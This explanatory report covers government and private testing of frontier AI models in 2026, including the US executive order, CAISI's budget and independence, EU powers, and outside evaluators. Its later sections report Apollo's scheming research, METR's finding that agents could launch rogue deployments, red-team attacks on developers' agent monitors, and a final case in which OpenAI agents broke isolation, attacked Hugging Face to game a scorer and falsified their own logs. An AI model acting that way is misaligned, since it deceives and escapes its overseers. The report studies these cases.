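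The standard argument also leaves out that AI buyers may not care about the risks. If Heron helps a stranger make a pathogen, most of the victims will be people who never bought Heron. A software firm that wants help with its code has little reason to pay extra for protection against that. It may even take a frightening result on a cyber evaluation as a sign that the model is good at programming.

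American federal testing has both information problems. CBS News reported that neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of the reviews or say who took part. UK AISI's published evaluations and the developers' own system cards give buyers some information, but the developers choose what goes into the system cards.

### The June order and the unpublished framework

The secrecy goes back to an executive order. The White House planned a signing ceremony for 21 May 2026, then postponed it over concerns about American competitiveness. The final version cut the government's review window from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

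During the delay, Lawfare argued that officials would still get access to the models through back channels if the order were dropped. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, had described that alternative as "opaque and essentially lawless". On this view, even a weak written arrangement was an improvement, because companies and the public would at least know the terms.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gives the main work to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, which must consult the Commerce Department through NIST. The order states no role for CAISI itself. The review covers cyber abilities and has three steps.

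1. The director of the NSA decides, with the help of a classified benchmark, whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

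The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, not from public release as news reports often describe it, so the public may have to wait longer. The developer chooses when to release to partners, and the order does not make release depend on a good test result. Section 3(c) rules out reading the section as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not rely on it in court if a review ran past 30 days.

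Lawyers and analysts disagreed about how significant the order was. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described it as voluntary in form but said it set up a substantial system for government review. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* found little sign in it that the administration wanted to regulate the industry. Both descriptions fit the text. How demanding the review is in practice depends on the framework that the order required agencies to write within 60 days.

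The framework was finished on time, but the White House official who confirmed this on 3 August did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The order had called for a framework designed "with AI developers", and Altman had visited the White House the week before to discuss the tests. Yet Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cited people familiar with the plans who said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had still not seen the details on 4 August, the day of the official briefing. It added that companies outside the briefing would have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argued that the secrecy affected competition, because the big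 companies had read the rules while open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records, and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group argued that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could use them, without congressional oversight. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

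The government refused in a letter dated 30 October, which included an index of the withheld records. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the index lists 30 records totaling 60 pages, and the government withheld every page. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July, for which the government claimed exemptions covering national security, cybersecurity information and internal deliberations. The White House had still not published the framework by early December.

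There is a reasonable case for some of this secrecy. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the tests are mainly meant to give the government a head start on new cyber abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway, and that nobody can truly certify a model as safe. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a White House spokesperson as saying, "Just because things are unclassified, that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them."

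The head-start argument justifies hiding test questions and the flaws that a model finds. It is a much weaker reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the general criteria, which Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues the government could release safely. Secret tests can still serve to warn federal network defenders, but they can't reassure a hospital deciding whether to buy Heron, because the hospital can't know whether the government tested Heron or what it found.

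### Ball's objection

Ball thought the order had failed on its own terms within a month. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), a 26 June essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, he argued that a programme presented as voluntary was really an involuntary licensing regime. His examples were that the administration had revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, and that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. Worse, in his view, nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a licence.

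Ball had helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, and he accepted that the catastrophic risks were real. He was also about to join OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in the question, though he presented the views as his own. SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* sets out his economic argument. Developers recover the cost of training a model in its first few months on general sale, so each week of delay is expensive. Investors in data centres expect a roughly global market, not a hundred approved companies. Ball predicted that the approach "will break the AI industry within three to six months". He also worried that limiting the best models to a few approved users would give more power to people who are already powerful.

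The Fable case supports only part of his argument. According to Third Way, the export control directive of 12 June came after another company found a way around Fable's safeguards and called to alert officials who had taken no part in the model's earlier evaluations. The case shows that the government could stop a model without a licensing regime or stated criteria. It does not show that the order created such a regime, because the testing framework did not yet exist. The administration later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed.

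GPT-5.6 is closer to what Ball describes. OpenAI received a request, which is hard to refuse two weeks after the government has shut off a competitor's model. According to Bot Mutiny, 28 of the 30 records in the index of withheld records are messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners whom the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The government based these approvals on confidential customer lists. The earliest message is dated 25 June, about five weeks before the framework was finished. Officials were therefore already approving customers, at least for early access, when Ball wrote his essay, though he could not have known this.

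The closest thing to an official answer is section 3(c) of the order, which disclaims any licensing requirement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet issued with the order, likewise presents the order as a measure for innovation and cybersecurity. But section 3(c) only limits how to read that part of the order. It doesn't affect the power to restrict exports, which comes from other law. The disclaimer also doesn't answer Ball's complaint about missing criteria, which the White House could address by publishing them.

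His forecast has not come true so far. OpenAI submitted Astra for review and began selling it in September. This is some evidence that a review can be quick, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI was free to skip it. A developer that declined a review and released its model without consequences would be better evidence that reviews are voluntary.

### British access and the place in the queue

UK AISI's access also depends on developers' goodwill, and the institute has less bargaining power. No British law obliges an American developer to show it an unreleased model. If the US government asked for its agencies to test a model before UK AISI does, the developer would therefore lose nothing by agreeing, while refusing would annoy a government that can restrict its exports.

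The June order already points in this direction by giving federal agencies access before "other trusted partners". It leaves open whether a foreign evaluator counts as a trusted partner.

The order of testing matters because time is short. If Heron's launch is 30 days away and American testers use the whole period alone, UK AISI has no time before release to run even its automated tests. The public would also wait longer for UK AISI's published results. This could all happen without anyone breaking an agreement, because access is a favour that the developer can give to one government before the other.

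### What the European Commission can demand

In the European Union, by contrast, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model if the documents a company supplies are not enough to judge whether the company complies with the law, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk at European level. It can require access to the model through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

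A company that refuses this access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about such a risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

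The Act still does not require a licence, so Heron's developer can start selling in Europe without waiting for the Commission to test the model. The developer of a model in the Act's highest-risk class does have to evaluate it and reduce serious risks itself. The Commission's powers are therefore most useful after release, when it can order changes to a model that runs on the developer's servers. They are much less useful against open weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. A developer can also avoid the test by staying out of the European market, but it would lose a lot of revenue.

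A legal right of access also does not supply expertise. A reluctant company can comply with a demand and still withhold its testers' informal advice, which UK AISI values. Companies may offer that help more readily to an evaluator that cannot fine them.

### Compulsory vetting or a voluntary trial

Third Way wants Congress to require a review of every frontier model before release, as the United States does for medicines. Its best argument, drawn from the Fable case, is that the White House can already block a model, and a law would set rules for using that power. Decisions would have to be based on evidence, treat companies equally, and either expire or be reversible.

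Competition is another reason to make testing compulsory. If Heron's developer volunteers for a month of testing and its closest competitor does not, the competitor gets a month's lead. Suppose the developer has four months to earn back Heron's training cost before a better model arrives. A 60-day review would take half of that time. A rule that delays every company equally removes much of the advantage of skipping the test, at least among companies that sell in the United States.

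The most serious objection to a statute is that it would give the power to the same people. A government that treats companies according to their political relationships could still do so under a statute, which would make its decisions look more respectable. Third Way concedes that putting release authority directly in the executive branch invites interference. It also concedes that agencies can be slow, and that the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act while AI developers release models every few months.

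The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, deals with the second problem. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access before first release and again after substantial changes. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release.

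That last provision protects companies from endless delay, but it makes the scheme depend on staffing. An overworked NSA would let models through unexamined, and an administration that disliked the law could weaken it by doing nothing. Congress would have to choose between these risks and those of the opposite default, in which a model stays off the market until someone approves it and officials could easily punish a company by delaying approval.

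The Foundation for American Innovation proposes a voluntary trial that the government could begin at once, without Congress. Developers would share with CAISI any models that have materially new abilities. CISA could then fund work to help local governments, federal agencies and private organisations prepare for the threats those models bring. The trial would be useful even if nobody ever judged a model safe. A water company that repairs its software before Heron's release, for example, benefits whether or not Heron would have passed a test. A voluntary scheme is also easier to change than a law, which matters while evaluators are still learning which tests work.

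The weakness of voluntary testing is that a developer can refuse. The company with the most to hide has the strongest reason to do so, and under the current American arrangement nobody outside would notice. The government could fix part of this without a new law by publishing its criteria and a list of the models it has tested, with dates. Buyers could then ask Heron's developer why Heron wasn't on the list, which would worry a company that sells to hospitals and banks. Only a legal duty would influence a developer that gives its weights away and has no customers to lose.

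## The arguments for and against government evaluation capacity

A legal duty to submit models for testing would achieve little if the government could not test them. Supporters of a strong public evaluator argue that the government has knowledge private testers lack and does not depend on developers for its income. Opponents argue that it pays too little to hire the right people, moves too slowly, and will end up deciding which companies may sell. CAISI's record provides some evidence on each point, though much of it comes from 2026, a turbulent year for the centre.

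### Secret knowledge and early warning

The government already employs people with the classified knowledge that some tests require. Third Way adds that a government agency could use classified information in its decisions more easily than a private auditor could.

The information also has to reach CAISI, though. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on a framework that OpenAI proposed in June, Khan (2026) points out that CAISI's staff need clearances and that other agencies need a way to send secret data to CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. Khan finds no usable arrangements of this kind and suspects that building them could be harder than gathering the intelligence. The TRAINS Taskforce and the classified testing in CAISI's agreements are a start. But the June executive order put the NSA in charge of the classified benchmark,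 so the argument supports government testing in general more than it supports CAISI.

Private evaluators could also benefit from some of what the government knows about threats. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a small group of cleared intelligence staff use this knowledge to improve outsiders' tests, without writing the tests.

A government evaluator can also warn other agencies before a dangerous ability becomes widely available. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says the White House hurriedly set up a task force in spring 2026 after Anthropic and OpenAI released models that were much better at cyberattacks. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, CISA, which defends critical infrastructure, still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos.

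CAISI already existed when the government blocked the Anthropic models in June, so its existence alone did not solve the problem. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the centre seems to have tested the models days earlier, but its results had little influence on the decision.

Developers can also warn agencies, as another company did in the Fable case. But a company that reports a flaw in a competitor's model has little reason to report the same flaw in its own. A public evaluator could check every model for that flaw.

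### Who pays the evaluator and who can question it

A private evaluator may lose its next contract if it annoys a developer. Congress funds CAISI, so no developer can replace it with a more lenient competitor. But CAISI still depends on developers for access, and they can stop cooperating.

Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI's security tests may be rigorous but are not independent of industry influence. The centre works through voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. OpenAI may simply want competent testers, but it may also prefer a familiar civilian office to the NSA.

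Companies can also influence evaluations through the test methods. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would develop some of its methods with the companies it evaluates. Khan accepts that some of this is unavoidable, because those companies have much of the expertise, but recommends that CAISI publish its methods, have outsiders validate them, and keep the final say over their text.

Supporters also say that a public body is accountable to the public. The Associated Press cites the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. CAISI does nothing comparable for American AI models. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged the administration in a coalition letter to release its testing framework, arguing that Congress needed to see it to write good law.

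Members of Congress can demand explanations from a government agency. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department in August to ask why the government had blocked CAISI from publishing model assessments. A private evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement would face much less of this pressure. But Congress may not get answers, and CAISI's public accountability is so far more potential than actual.

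### Judging other people's audits

Suppose Congress leaves testing to private auditors, and one of them reports that Heron gives an untrained person no meaningful help with virology. A Commerce Department official with no testing experience can check that the report is complete, but she probably can't tell whether the auditor used clumsy prompts, stopped too early, or chose volunteers who already knew the subject. She would also struggle to decide which auditors are competent.

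This argument for public expertise holds even for people who prefer private testing. Transformer reports that under the draft Great American AI Act, CAISI would license and oversee private auditors. Third Way concludes that both private and government vetting depend on a properly funded CAISI.

But checking audits probably takes fewer people than doing them, which limits how large a centre this argument can justify. The Institute for Progress plans for only a few staff to run general capability tests, because industry already does these well, but it still wants CAISI to run some and to review others' work. Staff who never run tests would soon lose the skill needed to review them.

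CAISI already shares some of the work. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the questions concern chemistry that could be used for good or harm, and that the best models answered about 67% correctly. A small government team can get many more tests this way, provided it has chemists who can judge the quality of the questions.

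### Why reports disagree about the budget

The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year and Third Way puts it at $15 million. Third Way's figure comes from the Institute for Progress, which adds half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology. The loan was spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Fiscal year 2026 ended on 30 September 2026, so by November $10 million was the better figure for CAISI's regular income.

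Even the $10 million for CAISI is a maximum. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the statement that accompanied the 2026 budget, which gives CAISI "up to $10,000,000" alongside at least $55 million for NIST's research on AI and its measurement.

The comparisons with Britain differ for the same reason. The Associated Press calculates that CAISI gets about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which implies about $80 million for UK AISI. Transformer uses a figure of $15 million for CAISI and says that UK AISI has almost six times as much, or a little under $90 million, and more than three times as many staff.

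### What $10 million could buy

As an illustration, if each employee costs $400,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, $10 million pays for 25 people. The Institute for Progress uses a figure of about $350,000 for a technical employee, which would pay for 28. If 25 people each work 46 weeks a year, the centre has 1,150 person-weeks. It could then run about 38 evaluations a year at 30 person-weeks each, with nothing left for computing, research or standards.

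The answer depends heavily on how deep an evaluation goes.

| Illustrative evaluation | Person-weeks each | Per year if all 25 staff test | Per year if half of staff time goes to testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests: 3 people, 2 weeks | 6 | 191 | 95 |
| Tests and expert probing: 6 people, 5 weeks | 30 | 38 | 19 |
| Deep study with volunteers: 12 people, 10 weeks | 120 | 9 | 4 |

The last column is more realistic, because some of the 25 would be managers, lawyers and people who write guidance. Computing also costs money, and the Institute for Progress budgets an extra 8% of staff costs for it, plus another 10% for contractors and grants. If CAISI did the same with a $10 million budget, it could afford about 21 people, who could do 32 of the middle-sized evaluations if they did nothing else.

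Annual totals also don't show whether enough staff are available at a given time. In a 30-day review, 25 people can supply about 107 person-weeks. Three middle-sized evaluations in the same month would use 90 of them, and the deep study would not fit even if everyone dropped their other work. Staff also have different expertise, so a network security specialist can't stand in for a virologist.

CAISI counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, which allows a rough check of the table's estimates. If the count starts with the first developer agreements in August 2024, CAISI averaged about 24 a year. This is close to the middle row with half of staff time spent on testing, but the count does not measure how deep the evaluations were. A centre of this size can plausibly test the most important models, but it cannot study many of them deeply.

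### Pay and speed

The best evaluators can usually earn far more at a developer. The Institute for Progress bases its estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. It expects that CAISI would have to use special hiring powers to pay senior researchers more. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

Low pay has not stopped CAISI from hiring well on a small scale. Transformer says many people think the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Some researchers accept less money for public service or for work they can't do elsewhere. It is less clear that a centre several times larger could find enough of them.

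People who know how to test frontier models have often worked for a frontier developer, and may want to return to one. Khan therefore recommends recusal rules and waiting periods before staff can move between government and a developer. Hiring from developers is also vulnerable to politics, because an administration that distrusts one developer may distrust everyone who used to work there.

The complaint about speed is weaker, at least for testing. Government agencies can take years to write a rule, but they can test a model much faster. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, CAISI evaluated that model in the same month that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released it, on 6 November 2025. CAISI and UK AISI also published a preliminary assessment of its successor, Kimi K3, in July 2026, the month of its release. Both models have open weights, so the testers did not need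 to negotiate access.

A public evaluator can test a model quickly when it arrives but still be a year late in hiring the people it needs, because budgeting takes much longer than testing. The Institute for Progress notes that the administration prepared its $27 million request for CAISI for fiscal year 2027 before Mythos and GPT-5.5 came out.

### Directors and the White House

In April the White House forced out Collin Burns four days after he became CAISI's director. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reports that it did so after realising that he had been a researcher at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, resigned in July after three months. Fall's departure is weaker evidence of interference, because an official said that the job had been interim from the start, according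 to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been acting head of CAISI since then.

CAISI's line of authority has also moved towards the White House. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited both men to co-manage CAISI six months earlier. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office.

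Critics fear that the White House could alter or soften findings to please the industry, but neither report describes a case of this. A White House official said the reason for the October plan was that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to decisions. Others told the Associated Press that the move could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is a serious argument for the move because CAISI's tests counted for little in the Fable case.

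Britain shows that close ties between an evaluator and the government can work. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, according to Transformer. UK AISI has nevertheless kept publishing its results, including embarrassing ones about its own testing. Outsiders can therefore notice if its findings start to look convenient for the government, which they can't do with CAISI's unpublished tests.

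People in both parties worry about political control. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says that the Biden administration tried to impose diversity initiatives on similar institutions, and warns that a future administration may try again. It recommends giving CAISI a basis in statute. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish and its duties harder to rewrite, but a president could still choose a compliant director unless Congress also limited the grounds for removal.

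### Whether CAISI really stopped publishing

The claim that CAISI has stopped publishing research is too broad. In June, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that Cairncross and other officials had told the centre to halt its public model assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order. Internal testing continued. Congressional questions also began earlier than the Associated Press suggests. The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) shows that Budd, a Republican, had asked for publication to resume by 30 June.

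Yet CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 both came out in July. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that, in the joint assessment, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. These were substantial findings about current models, so either the halt had exceptions or officials relaxed it.

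The Kimi K3 report appears to be the latest assessment of a specific model. CAISI has kept issuing guidance since then, including the October practices for handling incidents. On 24 November, two weeks after the Associated Press story, it asked for comments on a draft described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it.

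A more accurate complaint is that public model assessments seem to have ended in July, and even before then they mainly covered Chinese models. Khanna complains more narrowly that CAISI no longer publishes results on propaganda and censorship in those models, although the AI Action Plan recommended such research.

### Narrow coverage and the slide into licensing

Hatheway wants public research capacity to go beyond CAISI's national security focus and cover privacy, biased data and the reliability of information. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration's focus on national security overshadows risks to consumers and civil rights.

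Those are real harms, but 25 people could not test for all of them, and other agencies already handle privacy and discrimination. Khan points out that a narrow remit is also easier to run, though even this one is harder than it looks if it includes loss of control, which nobody has an agreed way to measure. The danger is that people will treat a good result from CAISI as a verdict on the whole model, when a model that is useless to a bioterrorist can still leak its users' medical records.

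Some critics fear that government testing will give officials too much power, rather than that it will cover too little. Once officials have a score for every model, they may be tempted to decide which scores are good enough for release. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow deployment, according to the Hindustan Times.

The Fable case complicates this argument. The government blocked a model with little regard for CAISI's tests, so having a weak evaluator did not stop it from using licensing-like power. CAISI's weakness probably made the decision less informed. Keeping CAISI small would not remove the export controls that the government used.

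Congress could also let CAISI evaluate models and recommend changes but not let it block a release, as OpenAI has proposed. Anthropic has instead proposed that the government be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail evaluation. Khan sees an advantage in not giving one official a veto, but notes that publishing a warning does not prevent a release. Recommendations are therefore most useful for flaws that are quick to fix.

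### Proposals for a larger centre

Nearly everyone who has estimated the cost of CAISI's duties thinks $10 million is too little. Their estimates differ because they assume different duties.

| Proposal | Annual budget |
|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act, at the current House ceiling | $20 million |
| Institute for Progress, limited version | $26 million |
| Administration's request for fiscal year 2027 | $27 million |
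| Institute for Progress, full version | $84 million |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million for setup |
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | $100 million |

In the limited version, CAISI would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards. In the full version, it would carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan. Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* also proposes that CAISI advise senior officials directly. The full version would cost about as much as the UK government already spends on UK AISI.

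The most ambitious plan, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, would expand CAISI into CAISI+, with 80 to 150 technical staff. Its three main functions would be evaluation, emergency response, and research on making AI reliable and secure. Its director would become the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could send warnings straight to the president and call emergency meetings of the National Security Council. Congress would authorise CAISI+ for five years, and the Government Accountability Office would review it after three.

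Much of the setup money would go to secure computing. Some tests need the model's weights, and a government computer that holds the weights of several leading models would be a prime target for foreign spies. The plan therefore includes a site cut off from outside networks and secure enough to resist attacks by foreign governments. The memo cites an estimate that the site would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models.

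The secure site is the most persuasive part of the plan, because it would take a long time to build and CAISI could not safely hold the weights without it. The emergency role is riskier, because although a director close to the president may be heard sooner, the president also has more reason to want a loyal one. Khan, discussing OpenAI's similar ambitions for CAISI, warns that new agencies often disappoint when they try to build several untested functions at once.

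Under the memo's timeline, work had to begin immediately for full operation in early 2027. CAISI's funding is still $10 million, so that date is out of reach. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes an alternative, a laboratory that the Commerce Department would sponsor as a federally funded research centre. Outside contractors run such centres, which can usually pay more than the civil service.

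More funding would not give CAISI more authority over developers. Which department houses it may also matter. Transformer reports that some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State Department because of the tension with the Commerce Department's commercial mission. A national security department would bring more expertise but probably more secrecy.

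### With only about five developers

Governments often use private assessors when there is too much work for officials to do themselves. The federal government does this for cloud computing, where approved private firms check the security of services that agencies want to buy. Khan questions whether frontier AI needs the same arrangement. There are roughly five leading developers, so the government could assess them directly, and might do so faster and more independently than a private assessment industry that hardly exists yet.

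In the illustrative figures, a deep study of one model takes 120 person-weeks. If five developers each released four major models a year and every model got this study, the work would take 2,400 person-weeks, a year's work for about 52 people, and cost about $21 million. That is twice CAISI's current allocation but about a quarter of UK AISI's budget. Computing, support staff and the evaluation of Chinese models would add to the cost, but the total would still be small for a federal programme.

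The advantage could shrink because developers update their models often and use some internally before release. Khan concedes that a growing number of versions could justify a mix of public and private assessors. Building either kind takes time, since CAISI would have to recruit dozens of specialists from the same small pool as private evaluators.

Khan's claim about independence also needs a qualification. A government team is independent of the developer because the developer does not pay it, but CAISI's experience in 2026 shows how exposed such a team can be to White House influence. Congress could reduce that exposure by giving the director a fixed term and requiring the centre to publish a summary of every evaluation by a set date. Without such protections, the public might not learn what even an excellent government testing team had found.

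## How private evaluators work inside AI companies

Private evaluators see unreleased models only on terms they negotiate with the developer. Most have worked from outside the company, often with only days to test a model before its release. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given one outside team roughly the access its own risk staff have, and in November OpenAI agreed to a more limited arrangement.

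### A small field with new money

The best-known private evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies how well AI agents work on their own and whether people could lose control of them. METR left the Alignment Research Center and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023, according to its *Updates*. CNBC (2026) reported in October that METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff and had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. The two figures are not quite comparable, because donors may pay out a commitment over several years. Even so, $71 million is about seven times CAISI's annual budget.

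Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. In December 2024, it was still looking for donors to commit recurring seven-figure sums, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024). It has since grown, and *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026) announced an office in Washington. Apollo is also building a security tool to monitor AI agents. If developers buy the tool, Apollo will have to keep those sales from influencing its judgments about their monitoring.

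Other evaluators specialise in different subjects. SecureBio tests whether a model's knowledge of biology could help someone make a weapon. Transluce, a research nonprofit, studies how models behave and what developers' own tests miss. Goodfire works on interpretability, which means examining the computations inside a model as well as its answers. Irregular, a security firm, tests models' cyber abilities.

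Commercial firms are also entering the field. Vals AI, which builds tests of industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC. The consulting firm Accenture has entered the field through Faculty, its specialist AI business.

### Testing a nearly finished model

Heron's developer can easily involve an outsider by sharing Heron a week or two before launch and asking for a report. OpenAI has supported such tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams used their own methods to study how well the model worked alone on long tasks, whether it would deceive its overseers, and whether it could plan laboratory work. Apollo's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, listed in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, compared the model with recent OpenAI models and with checkpoints, which are versions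 of a model saved before its release.

Private evaluators rarely have enough time. NPR reported that OpenAI and SecureBio agreed on five business days for SecureBio to test Astra. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, but then got only four business days. According to AEF-1, a set of minimum working conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice.

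Even with more time to test before launch, evaluators could miss risks from internal use, because a developer's staff may use a new model for weeks or months before customers can. In January 2025, METR argued that pre-deployment testing is an inadequate framework for managing risk, since a model can be dangerous while it is still inside the company. An evaluator who sees only the finished model also learns little about how the developer trained it or what it did during training.

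### Checking the company's own argument

Some developers now write risk reports, which argue from evidence that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. An outside reviewer can check that argument in more depth than a short test allows. In October 2025, METR published its first such review, which covered Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered its questions in writing, and let it interview key employees. By early November 2026, METR had published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

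In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development. The argument relied substantially on evidence the public could not see. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this evidence included internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs that work was speeding up, and a survey of how employees used the models. METR judged, among other things, whether the evidence was adequate for the main claims in Anthropic's report, but not whether Anthropic was right to keep it private.

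METR published two versions of that review. The second anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, and METR promised another update if the final changes affected its opinions. This kind of review works well for finding weak steps in an argument, but the company still chooses which argument to make. A risk that nobody at the company has thought of may never appear in the report, and a reviewer with a few weeks and a list of claims to check could easily miss it too.

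METR itself chose the subject of its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and saw private information about how the companies used them. Its main conclusion was that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR wrote each company a private report. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

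Evaluators have also tested the systems that developers use to monitor their own agents. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring, and METR published the results in March. In October, METR published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one of its employees and one from Redwood Research. In both exercises, the testers found new vulnerabilities that an outsider who could only send questions to a finished model could not have found.

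### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks about exploiting software flaws, when hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a Redwood researcher under contract to METR to investigate what the agents had done and why. They spent six days in OpenAI's offices over three visits.

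METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, so they looked for a way to fool the scoring program.

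METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. Better protection for the answers would therefore have done little to discourage them. Removing the impossible tasks, however, might have taken away much of their reason to cheat.

The investigators also found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsifications, all of them small. Anyone investigating an agent's misbehaviour relies on such records, so even a low rate of falsification is a concern for future investigations.

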